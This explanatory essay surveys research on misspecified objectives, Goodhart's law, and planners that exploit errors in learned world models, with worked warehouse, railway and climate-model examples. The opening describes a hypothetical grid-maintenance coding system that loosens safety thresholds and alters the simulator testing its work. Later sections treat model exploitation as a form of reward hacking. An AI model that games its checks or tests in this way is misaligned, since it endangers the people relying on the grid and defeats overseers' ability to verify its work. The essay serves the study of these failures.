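Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must put into an objective to make it safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding system that maintains the software for an electricity grid is scored on the number of power cuts. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its work. A designer can correct any such fault after finding it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

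Under one definition, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the levels that two kinds of ignorance would produce. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm. A highly capable robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something worthless.

The simplest version of their theorem treats every outcome as either safe or unsafe. Each outcome is safe with probability p and attainable with probability a, all independently. The planner knows which outcomes it can attain, but the designer has to fix the objective without knowing. If the planner is to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the objective must contain at least

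(1/a) × [v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

bits of information about the designer's preferences. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many safe ones.

If 1% of outcomes are safe and the planner must reach a safe one 90% of the time, the bracketed term is about 5.5 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the objective needs at least 5.5 billion bits. A person who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of such choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding system, perhaps terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. By their formula, a terabyte per outcome would mean that a randomly chosen outcome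 has about a 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion chance of being safe. Nobody has measured either probability for a real system, so the theorem doesn't yet show that the requirement can't be met.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. It means that learning about one outcome gives no information about similar ones, but people and machine-learning systems routinely generalise. A second theorem groups outcomes into clusters whose members have the same value, and uses the attainability of clusters instead of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a cluster is unattainable, similar ones probably are too. Their argument depends heavily on this correlation. If each cluster held a million outcomes and they were attainable independently of one another, about one cluster in a thousand would be attainable, and the requirement would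 fall from 5.5 billion bits to about 5,500.

### Large errors in the score

Other research treats the proxy's error as random and studies what a planner should expect when it accepts only the very highest-scoring options. This work formalises Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error. In the warehouse, the goal is true value and the error is the x² of damage that the score leaves out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the highest-scoring fraction of options and examine the goal among those as the fraction shrinks.

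When the error is independent of the goal, the result depends on how likely very large errors are. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, half of any high score comes from the goal on average. An option that scores 6 therefore achieves an average of 3 on the goal, and selecting for higher scores keeps improving the expected result. The correlation between score and goal among the top options shrinks towards zero, but very slowly.

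Power-law errors have heavy tails, so enormous errors are rare but do occur. Suppose the goal always lies between 0 and 1. Selecting for higher scores helps at first, but an enormous score almost certainly results from an enormous error and carries almost no information about the goal. As selection continues, the average goal value therefore falls back to what a random choice would give. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when further selection does harm in this way, and weak when it is merely useless. If the goal instead has a heavier tail than the error, high scores mostly reflect high goal values, and selection does not cause this harm.

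One paper suggests that even when the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, it might be unwise to be more selective than the top 14%. This isn't a general rule, since in the paper's example with heavy tails on both sides, the harm appears only when the planner picks about one option in four million.

Optimisation that does no better than random choice is disappointing, but it is disastrous only if random choices are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 shows that the result can be far worse than random when the proxy's error depends on the goal. If very large errors are most likely for the worst options, the average goal value of the selected options can fall without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

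Errors that come from omitted effects usually do depend on the option, as in the warehouse, where the error grows with speed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, however they are correlated. The average goal is then a linear function of the score, so a score that is useful overall stays useful at the top. In the warehouse, the relationship is a curve that turns down at a speed of 5, and good results at lower speeds give no warning of the downturn.

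Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the options with large errors have small values of the goal. In this case, the goal's average value falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the reverse of what the work on independent errors suggests. The harm therefore depends on which options have the large errors, as well as on the error's tail.

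In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study language models trained with a reward model learned from people's judgements and a penalty for straying from the original model. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about those models, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Their "catastrophic" outcome is much milder than that of Cross and colleagues, since it leaves people no worse off than with the original model.

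### From possible harm to likely harm

Some of these theorems show that a harmful proxy exists, but they don't show that training will produce one. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with a spike at the worst state unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible value function. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on how one measures simplicity.

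The researchers' railway example shows how much the assumption matters. Its four configurations have human values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the crash. Suppose training mistakenly gives one configuration, chosen at random, a random score between 0 and 1. The system ranks the crash highest only if the error falls on the crash and the score exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1 in 40.

More states can make harm more likely without making the worst state more likely. With 20 switches and random errors in 1% of the configurations, about 1,000 configurations would have mistaken scores above 0.9. If the best configuration is worth 0.9, the planner will almost certainly choose one of these mistakes. Its choice will be more or less random, which on a busy railway could easily involve a crash. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how often it occurs, because real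 training errors are not random in this way. A learned function tends to give similar states similar scores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute, so we don't need to predict which proxy training will produce. But it remains uncertain whether a real planner has enough control to push the omitted attributes to very low levels, and whether anyone would stop it before it did.

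*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation past some point does harm, is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI rather than just a possibility. Its reason is that the gap between what developers want and what a system pursues is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. Because nobody can find the harmful point in advance, the paper calls for a limit on optimisation. There is little evidence for this default. Normally distributed errors and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured both count against it, though neither rules out the dependent errors that omitted effects tend to cause.

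Maier and colleagues also stress that training never produces a system that fully maximises its objective, because data, computing power and the model itself are all limited. They count this as a further source of error. But it also means that the theorems apply less directly to trained systems, since they assume a planner that gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. Marklund and colleagues raise a related doubt about AI systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an objective in use, and they leave open when it would be safe.

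## What happens when the errors are in the world model?

Suppose the firm corrects the warehouse planner's objective to deliveries minus damage. The planner still has to predict the damage, using a world model learned from records. The records only cover speeds up to 4, so the model fits a straight line to them and predicts damage of 4x at speed x. This prediction is exactly right at speeds of 0 and 4, and wrong by at most 4 in between. The modelled value is now 10x − 4x = 6x, so the planner again chooses a speed of 10. At that speed, the model predicts damage of 40 and a value of 60, but the true damage is 100 and the true value is 0.

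The model's error is small where the firm has data and large where it has none, and the search goes where the error is large. This is called model exploitation. Researchers have described such failures since at least the 1990s, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports in its historical notes that the term became established only after work such as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper on world models.

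### How a planner searches a learned world model

Many recent robot planners work from camera images. One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a latent code, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Another network, the predictor, takes a code and an action and outputs the next code.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes the search as a loop. The planner runs its current plan through the predictor, calculates a cost from the final code and the goal's code, and changes the plan to lower that cost.

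Planners differ mainly in how they improve the plan. PlaNet uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which resamples around the best plans. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the candidate plans, giving more weight to those that score better on the objective. Gradient methods calculate how a small change in each action would affect the objective, then adjust all the actions together. Sommer and Schilling's planner, RP1, trains a neural network to make the adjustment.

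When the search ends, the robot may carry out the whole plan, or it may carry out only the beginning, take a new image and plan again. The second approach is called model predictive control. Until the robot moves, nothing outside the model can correct a wrong forecast.

### Why the search finds the model's errors

Some plans score well because they would work, and others only because the model overestimates them. The planner can't tell them apart, so it keeps both. Suppose 300 plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed. The plan with the best score will look better than it is by about 2.9 standard deviations on average. With 9,000 plans, the figure is about 3.8. Michaud criticised portfolio optimisers for the same effect.

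Errors in the world model matter less when the candidate plans differ widely in quality, because a good plan can still rank first despite them. But an effective search discards the bad plans early. The remaining plans are similar in true quality, so the errors affect their ranking more.

Learned models tend to be least accurate where they have little data, and a planner can propose actions that nobody took when the data were collected. Long plans make this worse because each prediction starts from the previous one, so one wrong prediction can leave the next starting from an unfamiliar state.

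### Value inversions on rich policy sets

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether a good enough model could avoid the problem altogether. It studies policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value J is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Let T be the true model of how the world changes and T′ the planner's model. A value inversion is then a pair of policies π and π′ such that

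J(π) > J(π′) under T, but J(π′) > J(π) under T′

Only the ranking counts in this definition. A model that overestimates every policy by 10 passes, while a model with tiny errors may fail.

The main theorem applies when the planner's set of available policies contains some policy and every policy that differs from it slightly in its action probabilities. If two models rank the policies in such a set differently in any way, they have a value inversion, unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

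For example, suppose a warehouse vehicle takes the main aisle with probability p and recharges early with probability q. Near the current policy, true value rises by 3 per unit increase in p and by 1 per unit increase in q. The model's first rate is correct, but its second is 2 instead of 1. If a new policy lowers p by 0.01 and raises q by 0.02, true value changes by −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01, while modelled value changes by −0.03 + 0.04 = +0.01. The new policy therefore scores higher in the model even though it is worse than the old one.

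The general proof uses the gradient of each value function, which is the direction in policy space where value rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. A neighbourhood can therefore be free of inversions only if the gradients point the same way throughout it. But a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for functions of this kind, agreement in one neighbourhood extends to the whole space. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption that they disagree.

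The theorem also holds for the set of near-optimal policies and for the set of almost deterministic policies. Confining the planner to good policies therefore doesn't remove inversions, but it may make them harmless. If every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the true best, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.1. The theorem shows that an inversion exists, but not how large it is or whether a search would find it, and it doesn't cover finite sets of policies.

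### Exploitation as a form of reward hacking

The same paper proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. If a planner's world model leads it to rank two policies wrongly, there is always an incorrect reward function that would produce the same wrong ranking, even if the planner predicted the world perfectly.

The construction counts how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose that, in the real warehouse, the better policy has a count of 3 for loading and 1 for waiting, and the worse policy has 1 and 3. The new reward for each action is the worse policy's count minus the better policy's, so loading earns −2 and waiting earns 2. The worse policy then scores −2 + 6 = 4 and the better one scores −6 + 2 = −4. The gap of 8 is the sum of the squared differences between the counts, which is why the worse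 policy always scores higher.

Not every error in the reward function can be reproduced by an error in the world model. Suppose one reward function gives a vehicle a point for each left turn and another gives it a point for each right turn. Switching between them reverses the ranking of a policy that always turns left and a policy that always turns right. A mistake about where a turn leads could not reverse that ranking, because the reward depends only on the turn.

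A wrong objective can therefore produce any ranking error that a wrong prediction can, and some others. But the construction starts from a pair of policies already known to be in the wrong order, so it doesn't help find such pairs. A fix for reward hacking would not necessarily also fix model exploitation.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since small inversions are almost unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines when large ones are impossible. It sets a tolerance ε and counts an inversion only if the two options differ in value by more than ε under both models. Whether large inversions can be ruled out depends on two other quantities.

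The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the fraction by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps. The model error δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no inversion exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

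H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a tolerance of 1, the most that a planner can earn in one step, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Planning roughly ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. With a stricter tolerance of 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 3.7 steps.

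The proof starts from a known limit on how far the two models can disagree about the value of any one policy. For an effective horizon h, the limit is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 10 = 1. An inversion larger than 1 in both models would require the disagreements about the two policies to add up to more than 2, so at least one would have to exceed 1, which is impossible at this horizon.

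The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because in one simple case the inversion is as large as the limit allows. Suppose a machine earns 1 for every step it runs. One button keeps it running, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of breaking it permanently. The planner's model swaps the two buttons.

| Effective horizon | Value of the safe button | Value of the risky button | Size of the inversion |
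|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 21 | 21 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 51 | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The model's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, yet at a horizon of 101 the planner earns only half of what it could have.

Within the safe horizon, a planner that picks the policy with the highest value in the model can lose at most 2ε, because the proof limits the error in each policy's value to ε. Staying within the horizon doesn't limit the loss to ε, because the model might give two policies almost the same value when one is truly much better, and this doesn't count as a large inversion.

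The model error is also hard to measure, because that would require the true probabilities for every state and action, including those nobody has data on. It is a worst case, so a model that is completely wrong about one action in one rare state has an error of 1, which reduces the safe horizon to 2 steps when the tolerance is 1. It ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a model places a robot's hand a millimetre from its true position, and the two positions are different states, the error is the same as if the prediction were a metre off. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robot models.

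A planner that looks beyond the safe horizon won't necessarily make a large mistake, since most models are not wrong in the worst possible way. Shortening the horizon also has a drawback. If a designer lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.5% of its undiscounted value instead of 61%. The designer has then replaced an error in the world model with an omission from the objective, because the planner almost ignores distant effects.

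### Plans that get worse as the search continues

An image optimised to make a classifier give a confident wrong answer is called an adversarial example. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a mosaic of coloured blocks a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether a planner similarly finds inputs that make its world model give confident wrong answers.

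Tian and colleagues took robot models that other researchers had released and ran them in simulators. In two of the tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent must go through a door to reach a point in another room. In a third, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The planner, CEM, tried 300 plans of 25 actions in each of 30 iterations. After every iteration, Tian and colleagues carried out the search's current plan from the start, without replanning. Most benchmarks report only whether the robot eventually succeeds, so they don't show whether more searching improved the plan.

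| Task and world model | Best success rate at any iteration | Success rate after 30 iterations | Share of solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube, LeWM | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 80% | 77% | 7% |

On Wall, the success rate peaked after 11 iterations, and doubling the search to 60 iterations reduced it to 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout. The planner had a working plan for 122 of the 148 Wall problems at some point in the search, but by the end it had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed.

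Tian and colleagues also compared pairs of candidate plans to measure how much of the difference in their predicted costs carried over to their true costs. On Wall, 85% of the difference carried over at iteration 10 but only 44% at iteration 20, when the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

In 2019, Rinu Boney and colleagues reported a case in which true returns fell during a search while predicted returns stayed high. The newer test shows how common the problem is across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. A long search therefore doesn't always spoil the plan, and the result depends heavily on the model and the task.

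The worst results, those on Wall, come from an unusual fault in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The search exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and retrained the model, the share of solved problems lost fell from 52% to 5%, and the final success rate rose from 39% to 82%. Wall is therefore a poor guide to how much harm to expect from a typical model, but it shows that a search can find a fault that an ordinary accuracy check misses.

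### Separating bad predictions from a bad score

A robot planner can fail even when its predictions are right, if its score is a poor measure of progress towards the goal. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall may have similar latent codes even though the route between them is long. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't prevent this. Stretching the codes along any direction and adjusting the predictor to match leaves every prediction equally accurate, but can change which of two goals has the closer code.

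They also replaced the distance between codes with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. In TwoRoom, with goals 100 steps away, this raised CEM's success rate from 13% to 73% with the LeWM world model. With another model, PLDM, it made little difference (52% before and 49% after).

Tian and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure by applying the planner's score to the image the simulator produced after running the plan. The gap between this true score and the predicted score comes only from wrong predictions. On Wall, the gap widened as the search went on.

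### Can the model recognise a bad plan?

A planner can struggle to screen out bad plans because the search has already selected plans whose forecasts look good. Tian and colleagues tested several measures of how suspicious a plan looked, using plans for problems that the search had already solved. They scored each measure by how often it rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, so guessing would score 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Measures of how unfamiliar the forecast looked scored at most 0.63. The model typically predicted realistic endings for plans that failed.

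Another remedy is to restrict the search to actions within the range of the training data. This would work well in the warehouse, where a planner limited to speeds of up to 4 would choose 4 and achieve a true value of 24. In the robot tests, it raised the success rate from 39% to 52% on Wall but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been out of range before the restriction. The failing plans combined actions within the range into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

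Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network on real data to estimate the total of the five actions between two successive latent codes. During the search, the planner applies this network to the predicted codes and adds a penalty when the estimated total differs from the planned one. A plan that relies on a wrong forecast tends to have a larger mismatch. The check raised the final success rate from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. It gave no significant gain for the planners that had lost few solved problems, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. The check is therefore best kept for planners that lose many solved problems, and Tian and colleagues recommend running their test first.

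Replanning also helps, because the robot can recover from a bad plan. The standard procedure for Wall combines replanning with searches of only 10 iterations, which stop before the plans deteriorate. With this procedure, CEM alone succeeded 88% of the time, and the check added one percentage point. On Cube, where replanning alone reached 70%, the check raised success to 81%.

### A planner that showed little exploitation

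Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for model exploitation and found little. Their planner takes five candidate plans from a learned policy, improves each with one gradient step, carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. They compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

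Spieler and Behnke suggest two reasons: the planner looks only a short way ahead, and replanning at every step corrects its mistakes. Both fit the theory and the results on Wall, but the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers did not vary either factor to test the explanation.

The planner's limited search is another likely reason. This version evaluates the world model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet in the same comparison, so it has far fewer chances to find an error. In separate tests of a related version, more iterations or a longer horizon sometimes worsened performance, which Spieler and Behnke tentatively attribute to inaccuracies in the model.

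The world model also kept learning while the planner was in use. The planner chose the actions that produced each new batch of experience, so when it exploited an error, the result went into the training data. The models that Tian and colleagues tested stayed fixed during planning, so their errors were not corrected this way.

### Retraining on the planner's failures

A designer can also correct a finished model in this way. In the warehouse, one day at a speed of 10 would show that damage at that speed is 100, not 40. If the model then joined its known points with straight lines, predicted damage would rise by 14 for each unit of speed between 4 and 10. Each unit adds only 10 in deliveries, so the planner would choose a speed of 4, which has a true value of 24. One day at a speed of 10 is enough to correct the choice, but the firm has to bear that day's damage.

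Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures on the Cube task with the LeWM world model. They found that the robot's gripper had missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better search couldn't fix this, because these plans were already good according to the model's predictions.

They therefore ran the planner in the simulator and recorded 3,600 episodes, including its failures. They mixed these in equal parts with the original expert data, retrained the world model on the mixture and then retrained the planner. This procedure follows Dyna, a 1991 design that alternates between acting, learning a model and planning.

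In the Cube problems, a robot that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time, because the cube often starts close enough to its target to count as solved. The adjusted scores below show how much of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gained.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
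| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Retraining more than halved the failures with PLDM. The gain with LeWM is less certain, since it amounts to three or four of the 150 test episodes, but Sommer and Schilling also report that the false grasps became much rarer. The world model and the planner both received extra training, and Sommer and Schilling did not compare this with the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training longer rather than from training on the failures.

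Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds for each model and reported the one that did better on separate validation problems. The second round raised PLDM's validation score from 83% to 90% but did not improve LeWM's. A retrained planner proposes different plans, which may exploit errors that the earlier plans never reached. Sommer and Schilling conclude that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and they leave open when it will return.

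## Does adding estimates for the omitted effects prevent extremes?

Retraining corrects a world model only where someone is able and willing to collect the data. The warehouse firm may not want to run its vehicles at top speed to find out how many people they injure. It can instead ask an experienced manager to estimate the damage, then subtract that figure from the planner's score. A figure that comes from a person's judgement and not from the model is called a judgmental estimate.

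The planner's original score for a speed x, from 0 to 10, is 10x, which omits damage of x² from wear and injuries. Suppose the manager estimates this damage at about 20 and subtracts 20 from the score. The new score, 10x − 20, is lower by the same amount at every speed, so the planner still chooses 10. If the manager instead cuts the modelled value by 25% as a precaution, the score becomes 7.5x, and the planner again chooses 10. The forecast falls from 100 to 80 or 75, but the vehicles run just as fast and the true value is still 0.

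A penalty of k for each unit of speed changes the score to (10 − k)x. If k is 8, the score is 2x and the planner chooses 10. If k is 12, the score is −2x and the planner parks the vehicles. The true value is 0 in both cases. Subtracting a linear estimate from a linear score leaves the score linear, so the highest score is at one end of the range. If k is exactly 10, every speed scores the same, so the score gives no basis for choosing 5.

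Flat and proportional estimates can help determine whether an activity is worth doing at all. For example, if the firm could avoid a fixed cost of more than 100 by parking the vehicles, it would be right to park them. But here the estimates can't determine how much of the activity to do.

### Why the shape matters more than the size

Suppose the manager realises that damage grows with the square of the speed, but has to guess the coefficient, k. The score is now 10x − kx². One more unit of speed adds 10 in deliveries and about 2kx in estimated damage, and the two balance at x = 5/k. The planner chooses that speed, or 10 if 5/k is higher than 10.

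| Estimate k | Chosen speed | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 18.75 |

With the right shape, an estimate that is 20% too low costs the firm only 1.6 of the 25 it could have had.

To separate the shape of the damage curve from its size, suppose the manager knows that damage at a speed of 5 is exactly 25 and has to guess only how damage changes with speed.

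| Estimated damage | Estimate at speed 5 | Chosen speed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 at every speed | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 5x | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 2.24 × x^1.5 | 25 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| x² | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| x³/5 | 25 | 4.1 | 24.2 |

All five estimates give the correct total damage at the best speed, but two lead the planner to choose the worst speed. The estimates differ in how much damage they add for a little more speed. At a speed of 5, true damage rises at a rate of 10 per unit of speed, which exactly offsets the extra deliveries. The estimate 5x rises at a rate of only 5, so going faster looks worthwhile. The cubic estimate rises at a rate of 15, so the planner chooses a speed slightly too low. The firm therefore learns more by asking the manager how much damage an extra unit of speed would add than by asking for the total damage.

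### Underestimating costs more than overestimating

In the table of quadratic estimates, using half the true coefficient loses all 25 units of value, while using double loses only 6.25. The planner chooses a speed of 5/k, where k is the estimated coefficient, so halving k from its true value raises the speed by 5, while doubling it lowers the speed by 2.5. The loss is the square of the speed's distance from 5, so twice the speed error causes four times the loss.

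A wider range of speeds makes the difference greater. If the vehicles could go at 20, an estimate of k = 0.25 would lead the planner to choose that speed, with a true value of −200. An estimate of k = 4, which is wrong by the same factor in the other direction, would lead it to choose a speed of 1.25, with a true value of 10.9. However large the overestimate, the worst the planner can do is park the vehicles.

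This depends on parking being harmless. If the warehouse supplied blood to a hospital, overestimating wear and injuries might stop deliveries that patients needed, and could be a worse mistake than underestimating them.

If the planner maximises expected value, the manager can report the average of the possible figures without inflating it, because the average already allows for the greater harm from underestimating. Suppose the true coefficient is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A manager who thinks in ratios might report 1, which is twice one figure and half the other. This gives a speed of 5 and an expected true value of 18.75. Reporting the average, 1.25, gives a speed of 4 and an expected true value of 20.

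### Uncertainty does not necessarily slow the planner

Suppose the manager believes that damage is proportional to speed, but thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 16. The average is 8, so the expected score is 10x − 8x = 2x, and the planner chooses a speed of 10. By the manager's estimate, the firm then has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60. The planner would make the same choice if it were certain that the rate was 8, because its score uses only the average rate.

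Uncertainty does call for moderation in a well-known problem from economics. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how a policymaker should act when the effect of a policy is uncertain. For example, a central bank might know only roughly how much a change in interest rates will affect inflation.

A version of the warehouse shows how the result works. Suppose the firm wants exactly D deliveries, and its loss is the square of any miss. A speed of x produces ax + u deliveries. The multiplier a is uncertain, with an average of m and a standard deviation of σ. The disturbance u averages zero and is independent of a. The expected loss is

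(mx − D)² + σ²x² + variance of u

The first term is the square of the average miss. The second appears because an error in the multiplier does more harm at higher speeds. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

x = mD/(m² + σ²)

If the target is 50 and the multiplier averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the best speed is 500/125 = 4. A planner that treated the multiplier as exactly 10 would choose 5. At a speed of 5, the warehouse hits the target on average, but the first two terms of the expected loss add up to 625. At a speed of 4, it averages 40 deliveries, but the sum falls to 500.

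The disturbance u doesn't affect the choice of speed because its variance is the same at every speed. If u were correlated with the multiplier, the best speed could change. For example, if u tended to be low on days when the multiplier was high, the two would partly cancel, and the best speed might exceed 5.

*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model*, a later paper, extends the result to decisions that repeat over time and finds that a policymaker facing this kind of uncertainty should adjust policy gradually.

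The moderation in Brainard's problem comes from the squared loss, which penalises a wide spread of outcomes. The planner with a linear damage estimate counts a gain of 100 as 100 and a loss of 60 as 60, so it has no reason to reduce the spread. But a squared loss does not always favour doing less. The planner that bought 20 spare vehicles to make its deliveries more regular also had a squared loss, but buying more vehicles reduced its variance, whereas higher speed increases the variance in Brainard's problem.

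### A control variable that nobody examined

Suppose the manager gets the damage from speed exactly right, so the score for speed is 10x − x². The planner also sets the loudness y of the vehicles' horns, from 0 to 10. Louder horns clear the aisles a little sooner, which the model values at 0.1y. They also damage workers' hearing, at a cost of y² that the model omits. The planner's full score is

10x − x² + 0.1y

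The planner sets the speed at 5, which is right, and the horns at 10. The speed contributes a true value of 25 and the horns contribute 1 − 100 = −99, for a total of −74. The manager's estimate raised the total from −99, which is all the firm could gain from speed, but the firm would still do better to park the vehicles and switch off the horns.

Turning the horns up can add at most 1 to the modelled value, while speed can add up to 100. An analyst who checks the most important parts of the model first will start with speed and may never get to the horns. But the planner will choose an extreme setting for even a small gain if nothing in the score counts against it.

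A crude estimate would fix this. Any penalty above 0.1 per unit of loudness would turn the horns off, and the firm would lose only 0.0025 compared with the best setting of 0.05. The shape of the estimate hardly matters because the best setting is so close to the limit. The difficulty is thinking of the horns at all. Dantzig had the same trouble with his diet, where each cap he added exposed another food he had not thought to limit. Some AI methods therefore add terms that apply to many side effects at once, including ones nobody has listed.

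### When maximising is right after all

The strongest defence of judgmental estimates is that maximising is correct if the estimates are good enough. Suppose each option's estimate equals its expected omitted effect, given everything the planner knows. Adding the estimate to the modelled value then gives the option's expected true value, so the option with the highest score also has the highest expected true value. The principal has no reason to reject it, however extreme it looks. If damage were 8x, a speed of 10 would be the best choice. On this view, bad estimates caused the trouble in the warehouse, not maximising.

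The argument is valid and tolerates some error. If the corrected score of every option is within e of its true value, the principal loses at most 2e by maximising the corrected score, as with a world model inside its safe horizon.

Both versions need good estimates for every option, and being right on average is not enough. Over the whole-number speeds from 0 to 10, true damage averages 35. An estimate of 7x also averages 35, so its errors cancel. It is too high at speeds from 1 to 6, by at most 12, and too low at speeds above 7. The largest underestimate is at 10, where the estimate is 70 and the damage is 100. With this estimate, the corrected score is 3x, so the planner chooses 10.

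As with errors in a world model, a search tends to find the options whose harms people have underestimated, which are often the options they know least about. A manager who has watched vehicles run at speeds of 2 to 5 for years has a sound basis for judging those speeds, but can only extrapolate to a speed of 10.

The number of options is also a problem. A manager can think carefully about five speeds, but no one can assess each of the 9,000 plans that the robot planner in Tian and colleagues' tests tried in a single search. Someone has to write a formula that generalises from a few judgements to all the plans, and the search can then choose plans that the formula wrongly rates highly.

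### Nordhaus's adjustment for climate damage

The economist William Nordhaus began developing DICE, a model of the world economy and climate, around 1990. It chooses the path of emissions cuts that maximises a measure of economic well-being, which depends on both the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. The damage studies it draws on generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. In an earlier version, Nordhaus allowed for such omissions by adding 25% to the damages he could express in money.

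The 2023 version instead builds its damage estimate from three parts (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*). At 3 °C of warming above preindustrial temperatures, the published studies imply a loss of 1.6% of world output. A separate study of tipping points adds 1%, and an adjustment based on judgment adds 0.5% for excluded impacts, bringing the total to 3.1%.

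All three parts grow with the square of the warming, so the judgmental part is about 0.2% of output at 2 °C and 0.9% at 4 °C. This growth creates the incentive to limit warming. At 3 °C, damage rises at a rate of about 2.1% of output per degree, and the judgmental part accounts for about a sixth of that. A flat 0.5% at every temperature would have added almost no incentive to cut emissions.

The older 25% mark-up also had a useful shape because it multiplied damages that were already curved. If the warehouse planner began with a damage estimate of 0.8x², the mark-up would turn it into x² and lower the speed from 6.25 to 5. But 25% of zero is zero, so a percentage mark-up adds no damage for a control variable whose damage is missing altogether, such as the horns.

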